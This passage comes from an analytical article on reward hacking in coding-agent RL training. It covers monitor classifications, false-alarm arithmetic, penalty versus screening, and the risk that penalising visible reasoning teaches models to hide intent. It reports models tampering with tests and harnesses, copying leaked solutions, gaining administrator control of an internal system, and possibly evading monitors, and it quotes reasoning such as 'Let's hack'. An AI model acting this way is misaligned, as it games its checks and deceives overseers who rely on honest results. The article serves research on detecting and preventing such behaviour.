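An exploit could also go undetected if it leaves its traces where nobody is looking. According to Rogero, OpenAI's models spent more than two months exploiting an internal software-management system during training. They first used it to pass messages and later gained administrator control. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed in early July 2026.

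### What Qwen's monitor found

The Qwen team hardened its environments before it classified the behaviour of a model called Qwen-Turbo on training tasks. It removed later commits and turned off the network wherever a task didn't need it. Qwen-Turbo passed 59.99% of its attempts overall.

| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Pass rate of those attempts | Difference from overall rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
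| Repository-history mining | 21.11% | 56.55% | −3.44 |
| Test-oracle tampering | 3.69% | 47.29% | −12.70 |
| Evaluation-harness tampering | 8.25% | 41.47% | −18.52 |
| Visible-test overfitting | 30.00% | 51.62% | −8.37 |
| Evaluator-aware patching | 8.78% | 56.39% | −3.60 |
| Solution artifact retrieval | 4.32% | 72.34% | +12.35 |
| External fix lookup | 7.03% | 61.69% | +1.70 |

The team classes the first five behaviours as exploiting openings in the environment, such as old history, visible tests and editable test scripts. The last two are active searches for a finished solution, and only these were associated with a higher pass rate. The team infers that hardening had removed much of the benefit of the known leaks, but that agents could still gain by searching for answers.

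That is plausible, but we can't conclude it from the table. Agents tend to look for shortcuts when they are stuck, so these attempts may have been at harder tasks than average. Tampering with the test harness could therefore improve the odds of passing a given task, even if attempts that involve tampering have a below-average pass rate. For the same reason, the true advantage of retrieving a solution may be larger than 12 points.

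The frequencies and pass rates together show how much of the reward was suspect. Attempts with a retrieved solution made up about 5% of all passes, and attempts with an external lookup about 7%:

$$\frac{0.0432 \times 0.7234}{0.5999} \approx 0.052 \qquad \frac{0.0703 \times 0.6169}{0.5999} \approx 0.072$$

Even if no attempt did both, that is about 12% of the rewards, compared with about 43% in the early run by Zhang and colleagues. The two teams used different tasks and definitions, but one would expect a lower share after hardening.

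History mining, at 21%, is harder to interpret. Because later commits were gone, the agent was presumably just reading the project's past in much of it. If a monitor penalised all history mining, the agent would learn to avoid a useful habit.

The team then trained with the monitor on. When a trajectory matches a high-risk pattern, the monitor penalises individual tokens. This is more precise than lowering the reward for the whole attempt, which would also discourage any honest work in it. The next table compares models trained without and with the monitor. A clean pass is one that didn't trigger the monitor, and the last column is the sum of the two before it.

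| Benchmark | Clean passes | Passes that triggered the monitor | All passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.5% → 65.0% | 41.4% → 0.7% | 77.8% → 65.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 50.7% → 66.3% | 23.8% → 0.8% | 74.5% → 67.2% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 33.4% → 50.3% | 20.6% → 0.1% | 54.0% → 50.4% |

With the monitor, clean passes rose from 40.2% to 60.5% on average, but the ordinary benchmark score fell by 12 points on SWE-bench Verified. Judged by the ordinary score alone, the model would seem to have become worse.

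*The Verification Horizon* also provides a measurement missing from the team's earlier report on Qwen3-Coder-Next, which described agents reconnecting to GitHub. In the run without a monitor, a growing share of successes came from the kinds of shortcut the monitor covers. Late in training, performance without these shortcuts fell sharply while the ordinary pass rate stayed high. This is much stronger evidence than a rising score that rewarding shortcuts can lead agents to solve fewer problems honestly.

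These results are weakened by using the same monitor to train the model and to measure its improvement. If the model had learned to obtain leaked answers in ways that matched none of its patterns, the monitor would have counted those passes as clean. Clean passes rose by about 70% as much as flagged passes fell, which is close to the share of copied fixes that models in other studies could have worked out for themselves. This is consistent with the model going back to solving problems honestly, but partly successful evasion could produce the same figures.

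### When most of the alarms are false

How far an auditor's verdicts can be trusted depends on both its error rates and how common hacking is. Suppose an auditor detects 95% of hacks and wrongly flags 2% of honest attempts. The table applies these invented rates to 10,000 attempts.

| | 2% of attempts are hacks | 30% of attempts are hacks |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks | 200 | 3,000 |
| Hacks the auditor flags | 190 | 2,850 |
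| Honest attempts the auditor flags | 196 | 140 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 49% | 95% |

An auditor that works well early in a leaky run can become unreliable as it reduces hacking. Once hacking is rare, about half of the attempts it punishes are honest, even though the auditor hasn't changed.

Real error rates can be worse than these. METR found reward hacking in 18 of 789 attempts by GPT-5, or 2.3%. If the error rates that Gabor and colleagues quote from METR apply to those attempts, detection caught 15 of the hacks and raised about 35 false alarms, so only about 30% of the flags were correct. These false alarms matter little in an evaluation, where people can read all 50 flagged transcripts, but the same rates would produce more than 1,100 false alarms in a training step with 25,000 attempts.

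A second check of every flagged attempt can remove most false alarms. In the 2% case, a second auditor with the same error rates would confirm about 180 of the 190 real hacks and only 4 of the 196 false alarms, so 98% of the confirmed flags would be correct. But this assumes that the two auditors make unrelated mistakes, and two similar language models would probably misread the same unusual but legitimate command.

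False alarms do the most damage on successful attempts. If the penalty is losing the reward, flagging an honest failure changes nothing, because its reward was already zero. Flagging an honest success removes a good example, which on a hard task may have been the only one in the group.

### What a penalty does to the update

Once its grader confirms a hack, Xiaomi sets that attempt's reward to zero before computing the group's average and advantages. Suppose eight agents attempt the duration task. Two write the function and pass, one copies it from `build/lib` and passes, and five fail. Xiaomi's real figures would differ, because its groups have 16 attempts and it also shifts some of the advantage towards the better-written solutions. The table gives the advantages under Xiaomi's method and three alternatives.

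| Treatment of the copied pass | Each honest pass | Copied pass | Each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.625 | +0.625 | −0.375 |
| Remove it from the group | +0.714 | No effect | −0.286 |
| Set its reward to 0 (Xiaomi) | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Set its reward to −1 | +0.875 | −1.125 | −0.125 |

Setting the copied attempt's reward to zero makes copying less likely and both honest solutions more likely. This works less well on the hardest tasks, where the copied attempt may be the only one that passes. In that case, all eight rewards become zero, so every advantage is zero and training doesn't discourage the copying. If the grader misses the copy, that attempt gets an advantage of +0.875, which can strengthen the habit of looking for leaks.

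A larger penalty would change this. Let $R$ be the reward for passing, $d$ the share of hacks that the auditor detects, and $P$ the amount it subtracts from a detected hack. The average reward of a hack is then $R - dP$. An honest failure earns 0, so hacking is the worse option only if

$$R - dP < 0, \quad \text{that is,} \quad P > \frac{R}{d}$$

A penalty equal to the reward for passing ($P = R$) cancels the expected gain from hacking only if the auditor detects every hack. With 90% detection, the penalty must be at least 11% larger than the reward. But a larger penalty also does more harm when the auditor wrongly flags an honest solution.

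Xiaomi nevertheless reports that confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of attempts throughout the final training of both of its models. This is Xiaomi's own figure, and it leaves out any hacks that its detection missed. At 2%, a training step would still include about 500 confirmed hacks.

The grader also doesn't cover every case. When its output is unusable, Xiaomi falls back on the original advantages, so a copied solution in that group would keep its reward. For some tasks that the model usually passes, Xiaomi doesn't use the grader and instead multiplies the test result by one score for the quality of the solution and another for the agent's behaviour. A low behaviour score could reduce the reward for copying, but *MiMo-V2.6* describes the reset to zero only for the other tasks.

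### A comparison of penalties and screening

The arithmetic above leaves out how a model changes over hundreds of updates. *Steering RL Training* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, tested this with a small model, Qwen3-4B, on programming puzzles. The prompt states that a function called `run_tests()` will evaluate the solution. The model can replace that function by defining its own version, though the prompt doesn't mention this. Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its answers. In runs without a countermeasure, it always discovered the loophole within 80 to 100 training steps, and it ended up hacking 79% of the time.

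The researchers compared two responses to a flagged attempt, a penalty and screening. The penalty subtracted the reward for a correct answer, so a detected hack scored like a wrong answer, much as in Xiaomi's method. Screening removed the attempt from the training update. The researchers combined each response with several monitors and trained three models per combination.

With a monitor that was always right, hacking stayed at about 0% under the penalty and 0.9% under screening. Both sets of models also solved more problems than models trained without the loophole, which surprised the researchers. The small rise under screening probably came from attempts that defined a fake `run_tests()` but also solved the problem. The monitor didn't count these as hacks, so training could reinforce the fake function, and screening did nothing to discourage it.

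Imperfect monitors also often worked, though less predictably. A probe, which is a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, was only 80% accurate during training, but combining it with the penalty eliminated hacking. The accuracy of another monitor, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5, fell to about 50% during training. It still flagged 85 to 95% of the hacks and gave some protection when combined with the penalty, but with screening, two of its three runs ended in widespread hacking. Across all runs, hacking exceeded 20% in four with screening and one with a penalty. However, screening harmed learning less, and scores were about 2.3 points higher than with a penalty for a monitor of the same accuracy.

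The run that failed despite a penalty shows the inequality at work. A correct answer earned 3 points, and proper formatting earned another 0.5. The researchers had made a perfect monitor wrong 10% of the time. A detected hack therefore scored 0.5 and an undetected one 3.5, for an average of 0.8:

$$0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 3.5 = 0.8$$

Most honest failures scored only 0.5, so hacking still scored higher on average. The researchers calculate that a penalty of 4 points would have lowered the average to −0.1.

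In runs where hacking broke out, the monitors' accuracy also fell by about 16 points between the start and end of training. In one run, the model's answers grew much longer, and the Haiku judge was worse at judging long answers. In another, hacked answers had more unnecessary comments and misleading explanations. The model may have been learning to evade its monitor, but there were too few runs to be sure.

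Two later papers, *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* and *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, extend this kind of comparison to conversations in which flattering the user earns a reward. The second also warns that training against a monitor could lead models to evade it, and that researchers understand little about how to use monitors well in training.

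The perfect monitor, the most successful part of the comparison, cannot be replicated for leaked answers. The researchers could build it because a hacked solution failed the real tests, but a recovered function can pass them. The result for the Haiku judge is more relevant. It suggests that catching nearly every hack can matter more than overall accuracy if the developer can tolerate some lost learning.

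### Instructions and visible reasoning

Instructions against copying, such as Xiaomi's, reduce copying but don't reliably prevent it. Rogero notes that models sometimes break a rule against cheating while mentioning it in their reasoning. The instructions still give the auditor a stated rule to apply.

Such instructions can also make exploits harder to detect. When the prompt in *Shortcutting the Fix* forbade outside solutions, the AI judges missed most of the successful exploits that human readers found, perhaps because agents mention what they are doing less often when it is forbidden.

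This matters because reasoning is some of the best evidence an auditor can have. Rogero reprints reasoning from the training of OpenAI's models that includes explicit plans to cheat, such as "We can circumvent verify to always return true" and "Let's hack". An auditor that reads such a sentence doesn't have to guess why the agent ran its next command. But Thaman found an explicit rationale in only 72% of reward-hacking episodes, and it often presented the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. An auditor that relied on stated reasons would have no evidence in the other 28%.

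If training penalises an agent when a monitor finds a plan to cheat in its reasoning, the agent may learn to hide its intentions while it continues to hack. This is Rogero's summary of a finding from *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, published by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI in March 2025.

This could happen because the update rule compares each agent's reward with the group's average. Suppose that two of eight agents copy the duration function from `build/lib` and the other six fail. One of the two first writes that it will look for an old copy, and the other just runs the commands. If the monitor reacts only to the written plan, the first agent's reward becomes 0 and the second's remains 1. The average is 0.125, so the first agent has an advantage of −0.125 and the second has +0.875. Training then makes copying without comment more likely,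 even if the model doesn't intend to deceive.

Later work supports the general concern, though much of it is about other kinds of monitor. *Steering RL Training* cites a 2025 study by Gupta and Jenner in which models learned to evade probes of their internal activations. The paper's own signs of evasion came from a model with its reasoning mode switched off, so they aren't direct evidence about hidden reasoning. Reasoning can also become misleading without being penalised itself. A model trained by Golechha and colleagues hacked while its reasoning described an honest attempt.

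One way to reduce the risk is to base penalties on actions and use the reasoning only for investigation. The Qwen team lists commands, network requests, files and patches as the record for its monitor, and doesn't mention reasoning. Developers could then read the reasoning in separate audits and repair the environment in response, as Xiaomi does after its regular offline audits. An agent couldn't avoid the penalty just by saying less, but some pressure on its reasoning would remain, because penalising an action also makes the reasoning that preceded it less likely.

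For most leaked answers, an agent's actions are good evidence of use, since it can't copy a function from `build/lib` without opening or copying a file. A fix that the model remembers from its original training leaves no such trace, so the agent's reasoning may be the only sign of where the code came from. If developers penalise agents for mentioning a remembered fix, they could lose that sign while still rewarding the fix.
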